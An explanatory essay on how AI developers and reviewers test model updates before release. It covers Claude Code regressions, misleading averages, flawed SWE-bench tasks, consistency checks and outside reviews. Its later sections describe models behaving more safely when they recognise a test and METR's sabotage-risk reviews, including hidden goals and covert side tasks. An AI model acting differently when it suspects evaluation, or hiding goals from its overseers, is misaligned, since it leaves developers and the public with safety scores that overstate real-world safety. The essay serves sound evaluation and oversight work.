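| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | shorter waits | less capable answers |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | faster restarts | forgetfulness and repetition, because of a bug |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | shorter output | worse code |

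Anthropic added the length limits to the prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. They instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no losses, so the company released the new prompt with the model.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the length limits had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The company withdrew the limits immediately.

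That result is less conclusive than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say how many items the test had, how many other tests it ran, or how uncertain the 3% was. But the drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing a line from a prompt also takes almost no effort, so Anthropic had no reason to wait for stronger evidence.

The weeks of clean results deserve at least as much doubt. If answers vary as much as they did on the invented example's instruction-following test, a test needs about 800 items to detect a 3-point loss 80% of the time, and a smaller test will often miss it. A wider set of tests before the release, with enough items for a non-inferiority rule, would have had a good chance of finding it.

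The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic had seen the loss beforehand. Its tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed and told the company they would rather have the more capable setting by default and choose the faster one for simple tasks.

Usage figures would not have shown this preference. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. People often keep a default whether or not they like it, so in a table this could have been mistaken for approval. A better check would have been to let a small group work with both settings and ask which one they wanted.

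The bug was harder to catch. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The model therefore kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code got through several human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff.

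Benchmarks usually start each task in a fresh session, so they would never have triggered the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. The right test would have been a set of long sessions that resume after a break, run on the exact version the public uses.

### Changes that hide each other

Each of Anthropic's changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems users reported.

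The causes were hard to separate because of their timing. The lower effort and the bug overlapped for 12 days. Anthropic restored the higher effort on April 7, but the bug continued for another three days, so anyone comparing complaints before and after the change could have underestimated how much it helped. The length limits then arrived on the same day as a new model, so either could have caused a drop in quality.

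Some changes also do more damage together than separately. Anthropic found that the length limits hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, and OpenAI suspects something similar in its GPT-4o update. With two changes, A and B, a developer can measure the extra effect by testing four versions:

extra effect = score with both − score with A only − score with B only + score with neither

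Suppose a model scores 80% with neither of two changes, 79% with either one alone, and 74% with both. The extra effect of combining them is 74 − 79 − 79 + 80, or −4 points. Someone who tested each change alone would have expected a total loss of 2 points, but the actual loss is 6.

Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test. Taking one change at a time out of the finished version, as Anthropic did, needs only 11 runs. But if two lines in a prompt each cause the same damage, removing only one leaves the damage in place, so both look harmless. The developer should therefore also compare the finished version with the incumbent.

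Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a longer trial and a gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable, and says more of its staff will use the public version.

### A flattering average

The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Li and colleagues steered towards safer outputs kept 97.7% of its average accuracy, which suggests a small loss everywhere. The separate scores, which they give in an appendix, look different:

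| Model | Reasoning (BBH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.4 → 90.4 | 73.4 → 77.0 | 55.5 → 50.6 | 74.4 → 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.6 → 38.4 | 74.5 → 75.2 | 37.6 → 35.1 | 55.2 → 49.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 88.8 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 57.4 | 29.5 → 21.3 | 63.0 → 54.4 |

On the first model, MMLU fell by 4.9 points, almost 9% of its original score, and BBH fell by 4.0. Mathematics improved by 3.6 points. Without that gain, the average would have fallen by 3.0 points instead of 1.8.

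The smaller DeepSeek model's average score fell by only 5.7 points, but its BBH score fell by 15.2 points, more than a quarter. Li and colleagues still describe the model as retaining utility well. MiMo's final MMLU score is below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so steering may have stopped the model from giving valid answers, which would be a different problem from lost knowledge.

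The first model would have passed with a tolerance of 3 points on the average, but it would have failed on two of the three rows if the same tolerance had applied to each. This comparison uses only point estimates because the table has no intervals.

Averaging over slices can hide even larger changes. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained open models on narrow tasks and counted how many of their answers changed on everything else. One update taught a model 400 altered facts while training it to keep its other answers the same. Outside the intended facts, only 5.3% of its answers changed, but about 90% changed in one slice of questions about related subjects that the update should have left alone. That slice must have contained less than about 6% of the questions for the average to stay so low, so a table would have needed a separate row for it to show the damage.

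### Level scores with different answers

A score can also stay level while many individual answers change. Usama and Qadir trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose by 2.2 points on medical questions and by 1.1 points on everything else, so a table of scores would show two gains and no losses.

Outside medicine, however, 7.7% of its answers had switched between right and wrong. With c for the share the update fixed and b for the share it broke,

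c + b = 7.7 and c − b = 1.1

so c is 4.4% and b is 3.3%. For every 10,000 non-medical questions, the update fixed about 440 and broke about 330. In a further 2.2% of cases, the model replaced one wrong answer with another, which accuracy cannot show at all. Little of this was noise, because rerunning the unchanged model with the questions grouped differently altered only 0.7% of its answers.

A model change commonly alters more answers than the change in accuracy suggests. Ten publicly available fine-tuned models changed 6% to 14% of their base models' answers, while their accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points.

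Many of the changed answers were already fragile. The updates on medical and legal questions changed more than half of the original model's answers where it had almost no preference between two options, but fewer than 1 in 200 where it had a very strong preference. Including counts of broken and fixed items in the table would have revealed the changes.

In another update, Usama and Qadir trained the same model to file science and technology news under business. It learned to do this for most of the articles, a gain of 83 points, but its accuracy on everything outside news classification fell by 10.5 points. The training articles had always listed business as option C and science as option D, and the model had learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of the changed answers on other subjects moved to C. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, the model still learned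 the filing rule and the accuracy loss disappeared. In both cases, an efficacy row made from the same kind of article would have shown a success.

The proposed check begins before training, when the developer declares which requests the update may affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration, so that nobody can quietly change it later. After training, the old and new models answer the same real requests, and the developer counts how many answers changed on requests outside the declared set. This needs no answer key. If none of those answers change, about 450 requests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of such changes is below 2%.

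A high count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the candidate is worse, because the method counts improvements as changes too. The method also works poorly for open-ended conversation, where just processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the chat responses from unchanged models.

### A faulty measure: SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a real problem report and the code it refers to, and the model succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping the sound ones. Developers then used it widely in their release announcements.

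Readers of those announcements saw the best score rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which seemed to leave 19 points to gain. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

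They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One task's tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem report, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, the highest score that skill alone could be expected to reach. The best model scored 80.9%, less than 3 points lower.

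Some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. On one, the hidden tests required an option that the problem report didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning recalled that option from the software's published release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions word for word, evidently because their training data had included part of the test.

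Both faults make a side-effect row for coding less reliable. Tasks that neither model can pass make a real loss look smaller. Memorized solutions can hide a loss completely, because a candidate may get worse at programming and still reproduce them. New training can also disrupt the model's recall of these solutions, which lowers the score without making the model less useful.

A developer can repeat the audit on a small scale by reading the tasks that both models fail and checking whether a correct answer could pass. It should also keep some tasks of its own that it never publishes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

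In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorization. After a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of all the benchmark's tasks were broken. That figure is better compared with the 16.4% of all SWE-bench Verified tasks known to be faulty than with the 59.4%, which covers only tasks that were difficult for o3. By that comparison, SWE-bench Pro may be worse than the benchmark it replaced. OpenAI warns that flawed tests can also distort safety decisions, since it uses such results under its Preparedness Framework.

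### When the test is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when good models score so close to its maximum that their scores hardly distinguish them. Saturation is a problem for a side-effect row even if every item in the benchmark is sound.

Suppose a coding test has 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are so easy that both models always pass. The current model solves 50 of the 100 hard tasks and the candidate solves 40. Their scores are 95% and 94%, so the table shows a loss of 1 point, but the candidate solves a fifth fewer hard tasks.

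A strict statistical rule can still pass a candidate that got worse on hard tasks. If the candidate broke 18 of the hard tasks and fixed 8, the standard error of the overall difference is 0.51 points and the unfavourable one-sided bound is a loss of 1.84 points. That is within a tolerance of 2 points, so the candidate passes the non-inferiority rule. Adding easy tasks would shrink both the loss and its standard error, so the pass would look even more certain.

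A developer can detect this by running a clearly weaker model, such as a smaller one from the same family. If that model scores within the tolerance of the incumbent, the row cannot show a loss that matters. The developer can then replace the easy tasks with harder ones before testing the candidate. It can also set the tolerance on failures instead of successes. In the example, failures rise from 50 to 60, and that 20% increase is much harder to overlook than a one-point drop in the success rate.

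SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can be close to saturation at 81%, so the developer has to know the highest score a model could honestly reach.

### Models that recognise a test

Approvers use a jailbreak row to predict how a model will respond to real attackers. The prediction fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness".

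*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that recognising a test and behaving differently in it can diverge substantially. A model that often spots tests may still act the same in all of them, so a high recognition rate doesn't prove that its scores are wrong.

*SayDo* (2026) gave models dangerous tasks, either as a single request or while they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the single-request cases and 6% of the robot cases. Most cases of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models in the study also behaved more safely when they suspected a test.

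Suspicion of being tested may not have caused the better behaviour. A task that looks staged may also be more obviously dangerous, so the model might have refused it anyway. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but guessed that it was probably expected to pour a liquid, and poured it.

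If suspicion does make models behave better, it can create an efficacy gain out of nothing. Let a be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, u₁ its rate of unsafe behaviour in those cases, and u₂ its rate in the rest. The table then shows

measured rate = a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₂

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate both behave unsafely at DeepSeek's rates, 24% of the time when they suspect a test and 39% when they don't. If the incumbent suspects a test 20% of the time, its measured rate is 36%. If the candidate suspects one 60% of the time, its measured rate is 30%. The table shows a 6-point improvement, but both models behave unsafely 39% of the time with real users, who give them no reason to suspect a test.

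Safety training could plausibly widen the gap between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in real use, because the training examples often resemble test prompts and may teach the model what a test looks like. A held-out test might not reveal this, since new prompts can look just as artificial as old ones.

The developer can report, beside each model's score, how often the model suspected it was being tested. If the candidate suspected this much more often than the current model, part of its gain is doubtful. But a low rate is not reassuring when most of the reasoning is hidden. In *SayDo*, the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, and Claude Fable 5.2 provided only summaries of its reasoning, none of which mentioned a test.

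*EvalDetectBench* (2026), from LASR Labs, uses transcripts of tests and real use to measure directly how well models tell the two apart. It identifies two sources of error that would matter when comparing an incumbent with a candidate. A question that detects test awareness well in one model can do little better than chance on another, so the candidate might appear less aware just because the wording suited the incumbent. The choice of model that produced the real-use transcripts also affects the results enough to change how models rank. *EvalDetectBench* therefore calibrates its questions for each model and adjusts for the source of the transcripts.

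It also measures how easily models recognise particular benchmarks, which could help a developer choose a less recognisable one for its efficacy row. Prompts based on real requests are probably best, provided the developer removes personal information.

Until it has such a test, the developer should treat the measured gain as an upper limit and check whether the release would still be worthwhile if the real gain were smaller. In the invented example, if half of the gain on jailbreaks came from the model recognising the test, the break-even weight would rise from about 1,700 spoiled requests per harmful answer prevented to about 3,500.

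## How a reviewer checks the table

A reviewer may be a colleague from another team, an outside evaluator or a large customer. Most have little time and see only part of the evidence, so they should start with the quickest checks. Some of these checks need only the table and a calculator, and they show which rows to examine more closely.

### With only the table

A row without its number of items is almost impossible to check, so the reviewer should ask for that number first. The reviewer should then check whether a higher or lower score is better on each metric. In the invented example, −7.0 on held-out jailbreaks is a gain, while −2.4 on instruction-following and +0.5 on over-refusal are losses. Anyone who adds up or sorts that column without reversing some of the signs will mistake losses for gains.

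If the interval is missing, the reviewer can calculate limits on its width. The incumbent followed 420 of 500 instructions and the candidate followed 408. The uncertainty is smallest if the candidate broke 12 items and fixed none, and largest if the two models never failed the same item, which would mean 92 broken and 80 fixed. With one answer per item, the paired standard error must be between 0.68 and 2.62 points, so a reported figure outside that range is a mistake.

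Even with the smallest standard error, 0.68 points, the unfavourable one-sided bound would be a loss of 3.5 points, which exceeds the tolerance of 3. The reviewer can therefore tell that this row fails the non-inferiority rule without seeing any answers.

### Is each percentage possible?

With 500 items scored right or wrong, every score is a multiple of 0.2 points. A score of 81.6% means 408 correct answers, but 81.5% is impossible because it would need 407.5. Brown and Heathers introduced this check in psychology in 2017 as the GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), which finds published averages that no set of whole-number answers could produce.

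A reviewer can sometimes detect a changed denominator without access to the data. For a percentage score P rounded to one decimal place on n items, the number of correct answers must be a whole number that is at least n(P − 0.05)/100 and less than n(P + 0.05)/100. Suppose the table gave the candidate's instruction-following score as 82.9% on 500 items. The count would have to lie between 414.25 and 414.75, but no whole number does. However, 408 correct answers out of 492 do give 82.9%, so someone may have removed eight refusals from the total.

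| Metric | Items | Step between possible scores | One-decimal figures that are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, held-out | 200 | 0.5 points | 80% |
| Jailbreak success, development | 400 | 0.25 points | 60% |
| Instruction-following | 500 | 0.2 points | 50% |
| Coding | 1,000 | 0.1 points | none |
| Over-refusal | 2,000 | 0.05 points | none |

The test would catch about half of all random typing errors in the instruction-following row and none in the coding row. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, and no evidence when the score comes from a large benchmark.

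A correct figure can also fail the check. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic assumed that each participant had given one whole-number rating, and found several averages that looked impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a model that answered every item three times, because 500 items would then give 1,500 results and the possible percentages would be much closer together. Partial marks and unusual rounding can also make a correct figure fail. On the 400-item row, 81 successful jailbreaks are 20.25%, which some software rounds to 20.3% and some to 20.2%.

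If a score fails the test, the reviewer has reason to ask how many answers it covers and how the developer marked them. Sometimes the problem is serious, as in a trial of relaxation for cancer patients. Two of the trial's averages failed the test under the stated scoring, and the journal later retracted the article after concerns about its data and p-values.

Rows for a classifier allow a stronger check, because several of their scores come from the same four counts: harmful requests blocked or missed, and harmless requests blocked or allowed. If a filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones, its accuracy must be 92.5%, so a table that gives 94% contains an error. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) extends this reasoning to scores averaged over several datasets, and the free software package *mlscorecheck*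 (2023) automates it. Its developers had used similar checks on research on finding blood vessels in retinal images and found systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers.

### With the developer's records

The reviewer needs the dated test plan, the log of test runs and a way to identify the model that the company will ship. Comparing the plan with the table shows whether anyone changed a tolerance, a scoring rule or the number of test items after the approvers froze them. The reviewer should also list every planned row that is missing from the table. There can be a good reason not to report a result, such as a broken test, but the row should stay in the table marked "not run". Rows that appear in the table but not in the plan also need an explanation, especially if they all show gains.

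The log should include the number of candidates put through the deciding test, since each extra test is another chance for a harmful candidate to pass by luck. The procedure from Zhang and colleagues requires the developer to record the sample sizes, the rule it applied and the outcome, even when a candidate fails. A log that contains only passes is probably incomplete.

Even careful researchers leave gaps in these records. Usama and Qadir, who count how many answers an update changes outside its intended subject, published digital fingerprints of that subject before training, but not of the tolerance. In one of their two tests, they made up for this by dividing the error budget by 16, to allow for four candidates and four possible tolerances. If they had also recorded the tolerance beforehand, they could have divided it by only four.

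A reviewer can also use a fingerprint to confirm that the tested model is the one the company will release. Software calculates the fingerprint from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. It should cover the weights, the system prompt, any classifiers and the settings for generating answers. A common risk is that the company tests the model at full precision and then quantizes it to save money, so the release table describes a model that no user will get. Comparing the tested model's fingerprint with the release model's takes minutes, but the reviewer should get the second fingerprint from the servers that will run the model, since the testing team's copy proves little.

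### With the answers themselves

For a closer check, the reviewer needs a file with one line per item that gives both models' answers and marks. Recomputing one blocking row from this file is usually enough to find a faulty formula. For the instruction-following row, the file should show 35 broken and 23 fixed items, which gives a difference of −2.4 points with a standard error of 1.52.

Reading the 35 broken items shows what kind of loss users would notice. The candidate may have refused, ignored a length limit or given a good answer that the marking software rejected. A reviewer who has time to read only some of the items should choose which ones, because a developer could pick the mildest failures.

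The unchanged items are harder to check. A reviewer who reads 60 of them and finds no marking errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% have the wrong mark. But 5% of the 442 unchanged items is 22, more than the candidate's net loss of 12, so the sample can't confirm that loss, though it is large enough to find a badly broken marking rule.

The check that takes the most work is to rerun part of the test, preferably on the reviewer's own equipment. Suppose the reviewer reruns the candidate on 100 of the 500 instructions. If its answers vary as much as the incumbent's did in the earlier illustration, about 8 results will change by chance. If 30 change, the reviewer probably has a different model, settings or harness. The reviewer should compare results item by item, because the overall score on 100 items is too noisy to confirm a loss of 2.4 points.

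### Results with and without safeguards

The table can show fewer harmful answers because the safeguards work better or because the model knows less. Suppose harmful answers fall from 20% to 10%. If the rate without safeguards would have been 80% for the current model and 40% for the new one, both sets of safeguards let through a quarter of the harmful answers. The safeguards have not improved, and anyone who gets around them will have access to a weaker model.

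Testing without safeguards also shows how much harm a successful attacker could do. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, asks companies to publish both results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a "pre-mitigation" model as one with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. Developers often train for safety and usefulness together, so this model may not exist at any stage of training, and they have to build a "helpful-only" version for the test. The two results together suggest different decisions:

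| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | probably safe to host or to publish the weights | may be safe to release, but safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | host it with restrictions, and don't publish the weights | strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Neither result gives an upper limit on the danger, because testers may fail to bring out everything the unprotected model can do, and attackers may find jailbreaks the testers missed.

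Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55% of the questions right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%, and both also complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. Someone who saw only the chemistry scores would have rated o1 and GPT-4o equally dangerous.

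The case study shows how to read the two results together, but it doesn't establish that any of these models could help build a weapon. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than making a chemical agent, and the researchers call their cutoffs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary.

Their comparison of what companies had disclosed, with additions from their shorter version, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), found only one company that reported both results in detail:

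| Company and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | scores | scores |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | whether a "low-refusal" version crossed thresholds | none |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | none | yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | one sentence on weapons; version unclear | one sentence on weapons; version unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen | none | basic |
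| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | none | none |

Model labels were unreliable too. Anthropic did not say how often its "low-refusal" models refused. Meta tested some models for cyberattacks "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Google's missing results mattered because customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

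The comparison covers models that are now at least a year and a half old, so it is weak evidence of what each company discloses today. Some gaps had closed by the end of 2025. When Bowen and colleagues wrote their short version, OpenAI had given no safety results for its research tool, deep research. METR later quoted an OpenAI finding that versions without safeguards were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers gave jailbreak success with and without the filters, but the unfiltered model still had its safety training, so a reviewer should ask exactly what the developer switched off.

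### Declaring in advance what an update may change

A release table covers only the tasks that someone chose to test. The method from Usama and Qadir covers everything else in a sample of traffic. They use the term leakage for the share of answers that change outside the area, such as medical questions, that the developer declared before training:

leakage = changed answers outside the declared area / all requests outside it

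A limit on all changes would not work, because a useful update is supposed to change something. If m is the declared area's share of traffic,

total change = m × (change inside) + (1 − m) × leakage

One update taught a model to file science news under business. News made up 8.9% of the questions, and the model changed 23.7% of its answers to them, so with no leakage it would have changed 2.1% of all its answers. The actual leakage was 21.8%, and only about a tenth of the changed answers were about filing news.

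A reviewer who watches the results come in and stops when they look good will pass too many updates. In a simulation where the true leakage equalled the 2% limit, recalculating an ordinary 95% bound after every 5 requests wrongly passed 33% of updates. The tests Usama and Qadir use allow for continuous checking and wrongly passed 3.3% or fewer. If no answers change, the more efficient of these tests needs 172 requests, instead of about 450, to certify that leakage is below 2%.

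None of the medical, legal or news updates that they trained with an ordinary, cheap form of fine-tuning could pass even a 5% limit. So they added a penalty to the training:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × (shift away from the incumbent's answers)

The software measures the shift on ordinary prompts that need no answer key, and the developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. These are the leakage rates on multiple-choice questions with β set to 1:

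| Update | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary → with penalty | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% → 3.3% | 15.9% → 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% → 2.2% | 15.6% → 3.1% |
| Filing science news under business | 21.8% → 1.6% | 30.5% → 2.7% |

With a stronger penalty where necessary, all six updates met the 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 requests. The penalty also limited the build-up of changes. After four updates in a row, ordinary training had changed 19.0% of Qwen's answers outside every declared area, compared with 4.3% with the penalty. For Llama, the figures were 41.1% and 5.8%.

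The penalty did little to weaken the intended change when that change was large. The news update worked as well with the penalty as without it, but Qwen's small medical gain shrank. On all the medical questions, Qwen's score rose by 2.8 points with ordinary training and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with the penalty.

A certificate doesn't show that an update is useful, because an update that does nothing would pass easily. The researchers tested 13 other updates, with different training methods and model sizes, on fresh questions. Twelve met the 5% limit, but for three of those, the researchers could not confirm that the update had any of its intended effect. Improvements elsewhere also count as leakage, so a developer might have to give up a harmless gain to get a certificate.

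The method works best when a model chooses from a list. Most of the experiments used benchmark questions in one prompt format, and a third model, Mistral-7B, usually exceeded the 5% limit even with the penalty. In the invented example, 58 of 500 instruction-following results (11.6%) changed, which would exceed the limit. But rerunning the incumbent without any changes altered 40 results (8%), so the incumbent would also fail when compared with itself. A reviewer should ask for that rerun before treating a failed certificate as evidence against the candidate.

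Regulators in some fields already accept changes that developers declare in advance. According to Usama and Qadir, the EU AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that a system makes as it learns, if the developer specified them in the original assessment. The FDA similarly lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications. Both arrangements work only if someone can check whether a change stayed within its declared limits, and these experiments suggest that this is often impossible for ordinary fine-tuning.

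### What outside reviewers have managed

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that a model is safe enough to use. These reports are much broader than a release table, but the reviews show what outsiders can find when a company cooperates. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, acknowledges that METR and an internal review team agreed with the stated level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

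METR had similar access when it reviewed the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the redacted passages would not have greatly improved public understanding, though it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

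For each claim, METR rated the reasoning, the supporting information and its own agreement separately. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own harmful actions was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the evidence, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised tests, and METR had seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. Anthropic also relied mainly on a small staff survey to show the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests.

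Anthropic's private answers changed some of METR's judgements. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. METR's concern was reduced because staff had checked that the unscanned tasks looked no worse than the others. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task. The model had probably done worse than reported, so METR became slightly less worried about that ability. But the problems also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

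In May, METR (2026) published a harsher review of another Anthropic report, on the risk that models such as Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a survey, and counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. In a survey of 20 people, one answer changes the result by 5 percentage points. METR also criticized the survey's size, wording and coarse answer options, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

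METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the months since the model's release had provided other evidence. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Approvers could likewise distinguish whether a candidate is harmless from whether the release table shows that it is. But they usually have to decide before release, without months of public use to make up for gaps in the evidence.

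METR reviewed the original and revised versions of the Opus 4.6 and research-automation reports and published both reviews, so readers can see which problems Anthropic corrected after the reviewer raised them. A company should keep the first version of a release table for the same reason.

These reviews mostly examined documents and the company's answers, alongside METR's own tests of the models. They would be much less reliable if a developer withheld a bad result or invented a good one. Outside testers can rely less on the developer by running experiments themselves, but Bowen and colleagues found in early 2025 that these testers mostly tested models with safeguards in place. The UK AI Safety Institute tested four leading models and published the results without naming the models. Those results give the public a general idea of the risks, but a reader can't use them to check one company's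 table.

### What the rules require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. METR quotes the provision on thresholds, which requires the framework to describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A reviewer can therefore compare a release with the developer's public commitments. But the provision lets the developer choose the thresholds, and it does not mention sample sizes, intervals or item-level results. It also does not cover a slight decline in a chatbot's ability to follow instructions.

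SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Bowen and colleagues point out that it did not explicitly require results with and without safeguards. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice did require each company to compare a model's risk with and without its safety measures, but Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this requirement.

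All twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 included some form of internal or external oversight, but only seven included a plan to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Without such a plan, a low score for a dangerous ability may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

An outside reviewer usually has to rely on a contract to get information about ordinary losses of ability. A company that builds products on someone else's model could ask for three things with every update: the number of items, the counts of broken and fixed answers, and the fingerprint of the tested version. None of these would reveal the test questions or the model's weights, so a developer would have little reason to refuse.
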